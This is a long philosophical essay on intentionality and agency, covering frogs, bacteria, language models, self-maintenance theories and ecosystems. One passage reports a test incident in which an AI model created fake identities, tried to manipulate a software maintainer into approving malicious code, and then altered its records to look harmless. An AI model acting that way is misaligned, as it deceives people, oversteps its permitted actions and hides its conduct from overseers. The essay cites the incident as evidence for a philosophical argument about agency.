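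That settles the matter only if someone inside has to know about the causal links. A neuron in your visual cortex doesn't know that it is connected to an eye, yet the connection may help make your visual states about the things you see. If so, we need to explain which causal links make a state about something.

### The frog and the pellet

If a state represented whatever causes it, every mistake would turn into a correct representation of something broader. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox in poor viewing conditions and takes it for a cat. Since both cats and small foxes cause her state, it would have to mean "a cat or a small fox", and Joan would be right.

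Teleosemantics tries to explain misrepresentation with the biological notion of a function. Natural selection preserved hearts because they pumped blood, so pumping blood is a heart's function even when it fails to pump. In the same way, a state can have the function of tracking cats and sometimes fail. Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In his sense, a state indicates a condition only if the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs, given normal background conditions. A state therefore cannot indicate falsely, but it can fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating, and so it can misrepresent.

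Dretske tested the idea on ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which for them is also down, into sediment without the oxygen that would kill them. An experimenter with a bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. The bacteria have misrepresented their surroundings if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but they have made no mistake if it is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske concluded that nothing in so simple a creature determines which function the magnets have, and at first he held that an organism could misrepresent something only if it could learn new ways of detecting it.

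Frogs raise the same difficulty. A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, and the frog shoots out its tongue at them. It usually gets a fly, but it will also snap at a pellet. Ruth Millikan looks at how the frog uses the signal. The prey-catching system's function is to feed the frog, and evolution preserved it because of the occasions when the signal came and food was present. On her account, the signal therefore means roughly "food here now", and a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken. Karen Neander looks instead at what the visual system evolved to respond to. It can't detect nutritional value, so on her account the signal means "something small, dark and moving", which is true of the pellet too. A frog can still be wrong on this account, as when one with brain damage attacks its own leg.

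Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show an implausible consequence of Millikan's account. A mutation makes the kimu enjoy red things, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley, which is the only reason the mutation spreads. On Millikan's account, the state that red causes in them represents the absence of predators. Yet a kimu would walk into a crowd of predators to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that nobody has found a convincing way to settle what the frog's signal represents.

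Still, the frog's signal means one thing or the other without anyone interpreting it, so it has original intentionality on both accounts. Both are also compatible with Searle's second premise, because they explain meaning by history rather than form. Two machines running the same program could therefore have states about different things.

### What the "starfish" state represents

To train an image classifier, engineers give it pictures that people have labelled, and an algorithm keeps the internal settings that best reproduce the labels. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training language models as a form of artificial selection, and the description fits classifiers equally well. If selection gave the frog's signal its function, perhaps training can also give a function to a classifier's state that people call "starfish".

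The state might represent at least three things: a starfish, a certain combination of shape and colour, or a picture that the labellers would call a starfish. In a good set of training pictures these nearly always occur together, so correlation can't show which one the state represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this point about neural networks generally and recommend examining what the rest of the system does with a state.

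COTSbot's "starfish" state lowers a needle whose purpose is to kill starfish, so on an account like Millikan's, the state represents starfish. That would mean the robot was right to reject the plastic models in the laboratory and wrong to inject the stickers. On an account like Neander's, the state represents the visible pattern that the software learned to pick out. The robot would then have been right both times, because the stickers had that pattern and the models lacked it.

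A frog that eats only pellets starves, but nothing happened to the robot when it injected a sticker. Only the engineers cared about the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a function can explain original intentionality only if it doesn't depend on someone's intentions. So if the detector's function is just what the engineers wanted it to do, its aboutness is derived, like the field guide's.

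A defender of the classifier could compare it to a sheepdog. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for a purpose, much as human labels determined which of the classifier's settings survived training. Yet few people would conclude that a sheepdog's perception of a sheep is about the sheep only in a derived sense. The comparison is imperfect because sheepdogs inherited their eyesight from ancestors that needed it to live. Even so, it shows that human involvement in the selection doesn't automatically make the aboutness derived. Training can plausibly supply a function, but it is less clear that the function concerns starfish rather than agreement with the labels.

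Relying on history also has an odd consequence. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact duplicate of a person. Because the duplicate has no history, classical teleosemantics implies that none of its thoughts are about anything. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls this kind of result arguably bad. A similar case is less far-fetched in software. If a random number generator happened to produce the exact settings of a classifier trained to find starfish, the new classifier would find them equally well, but on this theory its states would represent nothing. Nicholas Shea softens this consequence by allowing functions to come from individual learning or design as well as evolution. On his view, as Landau and Keren explain, the swamp duplicate's states would gain content as it learned from its successes and failures.

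### Language models and the world

A model trained only on text may process the word "starfish" but never receives even a picture of one. This is a case of what philosophers call the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad posed for earlier AI programs in 1990. It is like trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where words lead only to other words and never to the things they name. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish this problem from Searle's concern. Harnad asked how symbols could have a meaning of their own, whether or not the system that contains them understands anything. Language models process vectors, which are long lists of numbers, instead of symbols, but the problem is much the same.

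Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on linguistic form has no access to meaning, which relates language to something outside it, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied that a model's training text is more than form, because its words have a history of use. You can refer to Napoleon without having met him because your use of the name traces back through other speakers to the man. A model's use of the name belongs to the same chain. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts this reply but objects that it doesn't explain how that history could guide what a model does. The words in a printed field guide have such a history too, so the reply may show at most that a model has derived intentionality.

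#### Selection by human raters

A stronger claim is that a model's internal states, as well as its words, are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend it in a 2026 Brains Blog summary of their work, using the same two conditions as in the frog's case. A state must carry information about something, and it must have survived selection because carrying that information helped. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. Selection happens during fine-tuning, when developers train a model further to give helpful and accurate answers. The accuracy of an answer about Paris depends on Paris, so if a state survives fine-tuning because it helps to produce accurate answers about Paris, it has acquired the function of carrying information about Paris.

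They argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Researchers have trained models only on the moves of board games and found that the models' internal activity encoded the positions of the pieces. These encodings causally affected which moves the models predicted, which is better evidence than a probe's reading alone. But a board game is a favourable case, because the moves determine the position exactly. Most text determines the facts it describes much less precisely.

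Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that the fine-tuned model's connection to the world derives from the people who rate its answers. A frog with a faulty detector goes hungry regardless of what anyone believes, whereas fine-tuning corrects a model's faulty "Paris" state only if a rater knows the answer is wrong.

If most raters share a false belief about Paris, training will preserve the states that lead to the false answer, which suggests that the function of these states was to match the raters' opinions. This is the same ambiguity as in the frog's case. The frog's state could be about small dark things or about food, and the model's could be about what raters approve of or about what is true. Developers can avoid this ambiguity in some areas, for example by training a model to write code that has to pass automatic tests, but such training only requires the model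 to be right about how code behaves.

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary, asked why the states of ordinary industrial controllers wouldn't be about the world as well, since engineers also tune them until they guide successful behaviour. Shea's version of teleosemantics partly answers this by requiring a system to produce its result in response to a range of inputs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this requirement excludes a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes. It seems to exclude an ordinary thermostat too, but probably not every controller.

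*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) identifies a further gap in teleosemantics, which explains why a representation has one content rather than another but not how it came to be a representation. Selection can settle what a state represents only where a later part of the system already uses that state in an organised way. For a language model, someone has to find the parts that use the state, and Landau and Keren think mechanistic interpretability, which traces how a network's components affect one another, could do this.

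#### Shared structure

Other researchers look for grounding in the relations among a model's states. They compare two models by giving them the same inputs and recording which pairs each model represents as similar. If both place "dog" near "wolf" and far from "teapot", and agree on thousands of other pairs, their internal spaces have a similar shape. Minyoung Huh and colleagues found in 2024 that this agreement grows as models improve, even between language models and image models. They suggested that the models are converging on the structure of a single reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) discusses shared structure of this kind as a possible solution to Harnad's problem.

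Landau and Keren reply that similar structure doesn't determine what the states represent. A street map with no names might fit two different towns. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who proved that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlation. When Gröger's team corrected for this, much of the reported agreement disappeared, although some agreement on local structure remained.

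Rhee defends the more modest position that language models may have a derivative kind of reference. People's dealings with the world leave patterns in language, and training turns those patterns into stable numerical relations that affect what the model does. Rhee cites interpretability research that found features corresponding to particular entities, neurons that store facts, and directions of activity linked to emotions. Rhee admits that this evidence is indirect, but the position fits it better than either extreme does. A model's aboutness would come from people, as a field guide's does, but unlike a field guide, the model would also use it to produce its answers.

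Coelho Mollo and Millière think that connecting a finished language model to a robot does nothing by itself to make the model's states about the world. They are more interested in systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose developers train perception and action together, so that training preserves some states because they help the robot change its surroundings successfully. They also suggest that a model's states may be about features of the world for which people have no concepts. Unlike Brentano, they deny that having states about the world implies having a mind.

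### Directedness without mental content

Cojocariu doubts that aboutness starts with representations. A cat stalking a mouse follows the mouse's position and speed with its whole body, and Cojocariu argues that this connection to the world comes before any content that could be true or false.

Maurice Merleau-Ponty had developed a similar idea in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945). A practised typist can find the keys but may be unable to say where each letter is. He also discussed Schneider, a soldier with a brain injury, who could quickly move his hand to a mosquito bite but had great trouble pointing to a part of his body when asked. Reaching for the bite seems not to depend on the explicit knowledge that pointing requires. Merleau-Ponty concluded that the body is directed at things in its own way, through what it is ready to do with them.

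This bodily intentionality belongs to a living body for which things matter, so a machine has none of its own, but it can become part of someone else's. Merleau-Ponty observed that a blind person experienced with a cane feels the pavement through it and no longer perceives it as an object in the hand. A reef robot could work the same way if a diver steered it as fluently as a limb. COTSbot is a poor candidate because it navigates by itself.

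A broader version of the idea appears in an objection to Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science who separated agency from intentionality so that nonhuman things could count as agents. The objection is that he treated intentionality as something only human consciousness has. A tick has no eyes, but it finds its way up a blade of grass because its skin is sensitive to light, and one can call this directedness without assuming that the tick has thoughts. According to this objection, Latour could have used this kind of nonhuman intentionality to distinguish living nature from mere mechanism, which his own account makes difficult.

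The proposal is much less clear about machines. It draws on Spinoza's doctrine that every body strives to persist in its being. Read literally, the doctrine gives COTSbot some directedness, but it gives a stone some too. That directedness is towards continuing to exist, which is very different from having a state about starfish. If only living bodies strive in the relevant sense, the robot has no intentionality of this kind.

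The philosophers of technology Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek start from people using instruments. Ihde distinguished devices that we perceive through, such as glasses, from devices that we read, such as thermometers. Both kinds bring out some features of the world and suppress others, a selectivity that Ihde called technological intentionality. A listener at a lecture attends to the speaker and hardly notices the coughs and scraping chairs, whereas a tape recorder picks them up. Verbeek's best-known example is the ultrasound scan, which shows a fetus apart from the mother's body, as a possible patient, and so presents the parents with medical decisions. He also describes cases in which a device's directedness combines with a person's, as when a radio telescope responds to waves that no eye can see and an astronomer looks at the resulting picture.

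Ihde and Verbeek's account gives a machine a real but partial role. COTSbot's software picked starfish out of the scene, and the researchers on the boat then looked at them. The machine directed their attention, but it didn't need a belief about starfish to do so, and its selectivity was not true or false in itself. The account applies most easily while someone is watching. When the robot works alone and nobody looks at its pictures, it still selects some things and ignores others, but there is no human perception for it to direct.

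## Agency as self-maintenance: from bacteria to machines

Some philosophers think a frog's need to eat, which has no counterpart in COTSbot, matters more to agency than whether the frog or the robot represents anything. On their view, an agent is something that keeps itself going by what it does. This is a theory of minimal agency, which requires no mental representations and so covers organisms much simpler than frogs.

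The most widely used version comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009). They began with existing definitions from AI and robotics. A standard AI textbook, for example, counts as an agent anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which leaves "acts" unexplained. What the definitions share, they concluded, is the idea of a system doing something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in a particular environment. They turned this into three conditions:

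- *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is the source of its exchanges with those surroundings.
- *Normativity*: the system regulates the exchanges by norms that come from its own need to continue.

A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them, so the workplace lacks individuality. A clock's parts are at least joined together, but what belongs to it as a clock still depends on people who want to tell the time. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another, and so on without end.

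Asymmetry is harder to pin down. It can't just mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor can it mean having the greater statistical influence on what happens, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in almost the same way after the first split second. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead for a change in the conditions under which the system and its environment affect each other:

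*dS/dt = F(S, E)*

*dE/dt = G(S, E)*

*Δp = H(S)*

Here *S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of the environment, and each influences how the other changes. *p* is among the conditions that govern this influence, such as whether the diver's feet are on the rock. For a short time the diver's muscles change *p*, and then gravity takes over. The equations don't settle every case, because a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as an ordinary variable.

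Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the exchange? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
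| Bacterium whose metabolism guides it to food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tremor comes from the person's own body, but it isn't an attempt at anything, so it can't fail. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity either. Norms differ from physical laws because a system can fail to meet them.

### Self-production

The theory draws on autopoiesis, or self-production, to explain how a system could have norms without a designer or an observer. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed this idea in the early 1970s. Unlike a car factory, a cell makes itself. Its chemical reactions produce enzymes and a membrane, the enzymes speed up the reactions, and the membrane holds the molecules close enough together for the reactions to continue. Each process would eventually stop without the others. Virenque and Mossio (2023), in *What is Agency?*, likewise treat this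 mutual dependence of the whole and its parts as fundamental.

Maturana and Varela did not originally think that self-production gave cells purposes. Barrett's *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* traces that idea to a 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Varela, who took it from the philosopher Hans Jonas. Jonas argued that a stone goes on existing without doing anything, whereas an organism exists only as long as its metabolism keeps working. So the organism has to do something to keep existing, and some conditions are good or bad for it whether or not anyone is watching.

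Barrett finds later writers' definitions of value and normativity problematically ambiguous. One can doubt the step from what a thing needs to what it ought to do. A fire needs oxygen, but few people would say that it ought to get some. A hurricane keeps its form while air and energy flow through it, but it has no mechanism for steering towards warmer water when it weakens. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require an agent to produce itself and also to change its exchanges with the environment in ways that help maintain at least some of the processes that make it up.

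### A bacterium swimming towards sugar

The gut bacterium *E. coli* compares the sugar level around it now with the level over the last few seconds. It is about two thousandths of a millimetre long, too short to compare the levels at its two ends reliably.

1. *Run.* The cell has several long filaments called flagella, each with a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward for about a second.
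2. *Tumble.* When one or more motors reverse, the bundle comes apart. The cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second and ends up pointing in a new, largely random direction.
3. *Sensing.* Receptors in the membrane control an enzyme that activates a small protein called CheY, which makes the motors more likely to reverse. When more sugar reaches the receptors, the enzyme slows down and the cell tumbles less often.
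4. *Adapting.* Over a few seconds, other enzymes adjust the receptors until the cell tumbles at its usual rate again. It therefore responds to a rise in sugar rather than to a high level of it.

Runs towards the sugar last longer as a result. Suppose a cell moves only straight up or down the gradient, at 20 thousandths of a millimetre per second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds on the way up and 1 second on the way down. One run in each direction takes it up 30 thousandths of a millimetre and down 20, so it gains 10. Biologists call this movement chemotaxis. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the cell is guided only by one intensity that rises and falls, with no information about its own movement through space.

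The bacterium seems to meet all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water. Its motors move it to different parts of the water. Its metabolism needs sugar and an intact membrane, so sugar is good for it and a chemical that damages the membrane is bad for it.

The case is more complicated, however, because the sensing pathway responds to the chemicals it detects whether or not the cell can use them. *E. coli* also swims towards alpha-methylaspartate, a close relative of the amino acid aspartate that it can't metabolise. Here the need for food plays no direct part in the swimming. Other receptors in *E. coli* do respond to the cell's own energy production, and the table's example covers only chemotaxis that depends on metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open what to say about reflexes, which help an organism but work independently of the rest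 of it. Much bacterial chemotaxis looks like a reflex in this sense.

### Thermostats and robots that recharge

The thermostat, which Dennett counted as a degenerate intentional system, is not an agent on this theory. It doesn't build or repair itself, and whether the boiler is part of it depends on who is describing the heating system. The 20-degree setting is the owner's norm, since a cold room doesn't harm the thermostat. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that systems which satisfy only norms imposed from outside should not serve as models of agency. COTSbot fails to qualify as an agent for the same reason, because killing starfish does nothing to keep it running.

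A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when the battery is low comes closer. Its behaviour contributes to its own continued activity, which is the kind of feedback the theory requires. But an engineer chose the battery level at which it turns back, and its parts don't depend on what it does. After a month in a cupboard with a dead battery, it will be much the same robot when someone recharges it. A bacterium that runs out of energy usually falls apart. Laboratories keep frozen bacteria for years with their metabolism stopped, but a thawed bacterium starts rebuilding itself again, which a recharged vacuum cleaner doesn't do.

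A robot that made its own replacement parts from materials it gathered would come closer still. Barandiaran and colleagues also suggest habits as a less obvious route to agency. Each time you take a particular path to work, you become more likely to take it again, and the habit fades if you stop. A network of habits that sustained one another could have an identity to maintain, and therefore norms, even in a robot with no metabolism. They think this is robotics' best opportunity to address a strong conception of agency.

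### Why a language model falls short

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to language models. They accept that language models easily count as agents if having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world. But they think this view is too liberal because it doesn't distinguish actions from other outputs.

They argue that a language model lacks individuality because people and machines outside it produce and maintain it. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text the model is processing, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing.

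The model lacks norms of its own because engineers define the error that its training reduces, and answering badly doesn't put it in danger of breaking down. As further evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros note that a model can often find mistakes in its earlier answers when asked, but doesn't detect them otherwise.

They reach a mixed verdict on asymmetry. A bare model only reacts to prompts and keeps no trace of them. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goal. But a model's output also becomes part of its next input, so with suitable additions it can partly steer itself.

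They still consider language models important. They call a language model a "library-that-talks", whose answers have the structure of purposeful behaviour because purposeful people wrote the text it learned from.

### Agents with memory, tools and long tasks

Barandiaran and Almendros doubted that AI agents were reliable, even with added memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and help from other models, because small errors accumulate when no human is there to catch them. If each step of a task succeeds 98 percent of the time and no error can be repaired, a 50-step task succeeds only about 36 percent of the time. Agents that check their work can repair many errors, but better performance alone doesn't answer Barandiaran and Almendros's deeper argument, which is about what kind of thing the system is.

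*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a recent incident that is a harder case. During a cyber-security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to manipulate a maintainer into approving malicious code, all to pursue the goal it had been given. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

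This system seems to do more than react. Its fake identities changed the conditions under which the maintainer dealt with it, much as the diver's muscles changed the conditions of the fall. Someone else set its initial goal, but a person who dives on a coach's instruction is still acting. An agent like this seems to meet the asymmetry condition much more fully than Barandiaran and Almendros allowed. Agents also now test their own code and fix what fails, so the claim that a model detects errors only when a user points them out has become weak evidence against agency.

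Such an agent may still lack norms of its own. Fourie treats the deception as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which are unprogrammed goals that help the system reach a programmed one. These goals still depend on the assigned task. Even if the system acquired the goal of staying switched on, it would pursue that goal to complete its task, whereas the bacterium swims to survive.

Memory might be one way for an agent to become an individual. An agent that keeps notes acts on them and writes new ones, which resembles a network of habits. But unlike a habit, a stored note doesn't fade when the agent stops using it, and the model that produces most of the agent's behavior usually stays the same. If an agent also had to earn the money for its own servers, and lost its memory if it failed, it would have something at stake, like the vacuum cleaner that has to reach its dock, but people would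 still maintain it.

So Barandiaran and Almendros's conclusion probably holds for the agents of 2026, but it now rests mainly on individuality and norms and only slightly on asymmetry. They suggest that the shortfall may be a useful safety feature, because a system that created its own norms could adopt ours but could also revolt.

### Must an agent be alive?

Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly say that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless takes the theory to require metabolism and concludes that artificial systems cannot have even minimal agency. On that reading, the theory would exclude machines by definition, and we would learn little from applying it to them. But if metabolism is not required, it becomes unclear which systems the theory excludes. Barandiaran and colleagues mention social habits as possible parts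 of a self-maintaining network, so a long-lived custom might qualify as an agent, and some writers see self-production in the whole biosphere, which they call Gaia.

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same three conditions and finds that every AI system meets them. Each has hardware or software that sets it apart, uses computing resources to affect its surroundings, and pursues a programmed goal. But this relaxes the conditions, because Barandiaran and colleagues don't count a programmed goal as a norm and had already rejected energy use as the test of asymmetry. Longin also objects that the result gives diagnostic software the same level of agency as a humanoid robot, and proposes several grades of agency between the minimal and the intentional.

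The self-maintenance theory is best defended as an account of how a system works now, regardless of where its goals came from. On this account, COTSbot isn't an agent because nothing is at stake for it, and it doesn't matter that engineers designed it. Natural selection built the bacterium's sensors in much the same way, and the bacterium didn't choose to need sugar. A bacterium that formed by chance, like Davidson's swamp duplicate, would need sugar at once and so would have norms at once. A bacterium that engineers assembled molecule by molecule would also be an agent.

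Another answer, based on learning, comes from Watson (2023). *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* looks for systems that give up short-term gains for long-term ones. The system itself can have this ability, and not just its parts or its designer, if experience has reorganised the relationships among the parts. Neural networks may partly fit this account, because training reorganises the connections among their parts. But Watson adds that the learning should not presuppose a reward function for the system as a whole, and developers usually train language models by scoring the whole system's output.

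### One scale for cells and machines

The biologist Michael Levin avoids the question of what is alive by placing cells, tissues, animals and machines on one scale, with no point at which agency begins. A thing's place on the scale depends on the most effective way to change what it does. You have to alter the parts of a mechanical clock, but you need only change the setting of a thermostat. You can train a dog with rewards and persuade a person with reasons.

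Levin's approach is close to Dennett's, and the two have written together. It can reverse the ranking that self-maintenance gives. A language model ranks far above a bacterium on Levin's scale because you can redirect the model by explaining what you want, but only the bacterium maintains itself. The two theories measure different things, so a machine's high place on Levin's scale doesn't refute Barandiaran and Almendros.

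In *Biological agency* (2025), which attacks most talk of agency in biology, James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne object to this kind of gradualism. They argue that birds descend from wingless dinosaurs, but saying that those dinosaurs could also fly, only less well, explains nothing about flight. The comparison works against using a scale to explain how minds evolved. It has less force if the scale is only a guide to which methods of control will work, because researchers can test that directly.

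### Does agency explain anything in biology?

The biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh argued in 2022 that agency fills gaps that gene-focused biology leaves in explaining how traits develop, how organisms inherit them and how new ones arise. As Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) reports, they define agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to its conditions. Walsh had argued in an earlier book that goal-directedness is basic to organisms. *Forces, friction and fractionation*, a review of that book, finds this view intuitive and a useful corrective to the idea that biology is only about genes.

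Behavioural drive, for example, seems to support them. Suppose some animals begin to eat an unfamiliar plant, though no gene makes them do so. Their new diet changes which traits help them survive, and later generations evolve accordingly. The animals' behaviour has then helped to direct their evolution.

DiFrisco and Gawne reply that biologists can already explain such things with mechanisms and natural selection. If you say that a wound heals because the organism has agency and aims to heal, you can't predict when healing will fail. Knowing the signalling molecules and feedback involved can help with that, and natural selection explains why the feedback usually works. They also doubt that anyone could test whether an organism as a whole causes what its parts do, because no experiment can change the whole without changing some part of it.

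Behaviour alone does not show what an organism's goal is, either. Males of *Antechinus*, a group of small marsupials, mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season, while males kept away from females live longer. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that one has to count offspring to find out whether this behaviour is adaptive. The case is also difficult for the self-maintenance theory, because the mating does not help the male survive. Barandiaran and colleagues could say that a person's hunger strike maintains an identity made of habits and commitments, but that explanation is much less plausible for a marsupial's mating.

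Sultan replies that the critics have misread the proposal, and that agency as she describes it is a physical, testable property that involves neither conscious desire nor intentionality. In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, Ball agrees that the claim that mechanisms and selection can't explain agency would need strong proof, but argues that the critics wrongly treat agency as a rival to those explanations. This defence makes the idea more credible but also less distinctive. The philosopher Samir Okasha told Quanta Magazine that "agency" often seems to be just a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different conditions.

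*Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) defends a more practical use of explanations in terms of goals. These explanations can be shorter and need less computation than step-by-step ones, and they can suggest hypotheses about how something works, but they risk leaving things out.

In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda says a scientific account of agency should locate agency among the causes of things and show that explanations need it. The self-maintenance theory does well on the first requirement, because it points to a physical organisation that cells have and present machines lack. It has more difficulty with the second. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that cells maintain themselves in this way, but note that biologists can describe the whole process without using the word "agency". Henry Potter, who works on agency with the neuroscientist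 Kevin Mitchell, thinks researchers should make progress by developing measures for the different dimensions of agency.

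## Whether an ecosystem can be an agent

If agency is self-maintenance, every bacterium, coral polyp and starfish on a coral reef is an agent. It doesn't follow that the reef is an agent too, just as a thermostat in every house on a street doesn't give the street itself a thermostat. Ecologists have argued for about a century over whether the organisms in one place form a whole that does anything, and the claim that a reef or a forest acts depends on the answer.

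### Organism or coincidence

As Armstrong and Hughes (2021) recount in *All is in Formation*, the early twentieth-century American botanist Frederic Clements described plant communities as "complex organisms" that ecologists could study as rigorously as physiologists study an animal. An abandoned field fills first with weeds, then with shrubs and finally with trees. Clements saw this succession as the growth of one living thing towards maturity, which he called the climax. John Phillips later wrote of "superorganisms" with qualities that their members lack.

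Henry Gleason, another American botanist, replied in 1926 that a plant community is little more than a coincidence. Seeds land largely by chance, and each species grows wherever the soil, water and light suit it. Two kinds of tree grow side by side because they tolerate similar conditions, and if those conditions changed, each would spread or die back independently of the other.

If a forest is an organism, it should shift north or south as a unit when the climate changes. O'Neill (2001), in *Is It Time to Bury the Ecosystem Concept?*, cites pollen records showing that each species, even a dominant one, moved in or out of an area by itself during the glacial cycles. This is strong evidence for Gleason's account of which species live together, but it doesn't settle whether species that happen to be neighbours regulate anything together while they remain neighbours.

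### A concept modelled on machines

The British botanist Arthur Tansley coined the word "ecosystem" in 1935 for a living community and its physical surroundings. Donhauser thinks there is a reasonable case that Tansley was an antirealist about ecosystems, meaning that he saw them as ways we divide up nature rather than things that exist independently of us.

The concept soon became more definite. O'Neill traces it to Systems Analysis, which emerged from the Second World War and treated complex things as sets of components whose feedback loops keep the whole near equilibrium. Eugene Odum's 1953 textbook accordingly defined an ecosystem as a natural unit whose living and nonliving parts interact to produce a stable system. His brother Howard invented an "energy circuit language" for drawing anything from a food chain to the biosphere. Hammond finds both an organic and a mechanical metaphor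 in the Odums' work, because they added feedback to the older picture of the organism. Pringle, in *Un/Civil Engineering*, calls "ecosystem" a machinic term that let ideas pass between ecology and economics. This history makes the resemblance between ecosystems and self-regulating machines less impressive, because a definition that includes stability can't be evidence that ecosystems keep themselves stable.

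In 1979 two physiologists, Engelberg and Boyarsky, denied that ecosystems are cybernetic systems, which control themselves through feedback. *La metáfora cibernética y los ecosistemas* explains that a cybernetic system has a network that carries information among its parts and regulates the whole. An animal has nerves and hormones for this, but Engelberg and Boyarsky found no such network across an entire ecosystem.

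Patten and Odum (1981) took the opposite view in *The Cybernetic Nature of Ecosystems*. In the view that Mathew summarises in *Cybernetic nature of ecosystem*, physical and chemical signals connect all the parts of an ecosystem, and control is "internal and diffuse" rather than located in a separate device. Eugene Odum also pointed out that small flows of energy can control very large ones, much as the small current in a thermostat controls a boiler.

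Suppose deer multiply in a wood, then wolves multiply, and the deer decline again. One side can call this negative feedback with no controller. The other can answer that nothing in the wood registers the number of deer and compares it with anything. Both descriptions are accurate, and more population data won't settle the disagreement, which is over whether feedback needs a signal to count as control.

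Bergandi (2000), in *Eco-cybernetics*, raises a different objection to the Odums. They insisted that an ecosystem is more than the sum of its parts, but then translated all its properties into flows of energy. The energy passing through a forest is a total, like the weight of a crowd, so it gives us no reason to think that the forest does anything beyond what its plants and animals do.

It is also hard to find where one ecosystem stops. Predators range so widely that a calculation for a single plot may give half a predator. A damaged forest recovers partly because seeds and animals arrive from outside, so O'Neill argues that processes inside the boundary can't explain its stability. He also asks whether ecosystems die. When a clear northern lake fills with nutrients and its species change, the ecosystem has survived in an altered state if it is defined as whatever functions at that location,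 but has died and been replaced if it is defined as a list of species. According to *Systems Ecology Reloaded*, Howard Odum never managed to show that ecosystem boundaries exist in nature. *Environmental Ethics* discusses a stronger critique by Mark Sagoff, who called the ecosystem as a scientific object a "pointless hodgepodge".

### Daisyworld

One way to avoid the boundary problem is to consider a whole planet. The British chemist James Lovelock proposed the Gaia hypothesis in 1972 and developed it with the American biologist Lynn Margulis. It holds that life helps to keep the Earth's surface fit for life. Critics objected that organisms would need foresight to do that. Lovelock invented an imaginary planet, Daisyworld, to show that they wouldn't (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, *Daisyworld*, 2008).

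Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, give the full model. Black and white daisies grow on a cloudless planet. Its albedo, the fraction of sunlight it reflects, is 0.5 where the ground is bare, 0.25 under black daisies and 0.75 under white ones. Each kind spreads or shrinks according to

*dα/dt = α(xβ − γ)*

where *α* is the fraction of the planet that this kind covers and *x* is the fraction still bare. *β* is the growth rate and *γ* the death rate, which is 0.3. Growth depends on the temperature *T* where the daisy stands:

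*β = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − T)²*

Daisies therefore grow fastest at 22.5 °C and not at all at 5 °C or 40 °C. The planet's overall temperature, *Tₑ*, is the one at which it radiates as much energy as it absorbs:

*σ(Tₑ + 273)⁴ = SL(1 − A)*

*A* is the average albedo, *S* is 917 watts per square metre, and *L* is the brightness of the sun relative to a standard value of 1. *σ* is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in the same units. Finally, dark patches are warmer than pale ones. A patch with albedo *Aₚ* has the temperature

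*T = Tₑ + 20 × (A − Aₚ)*

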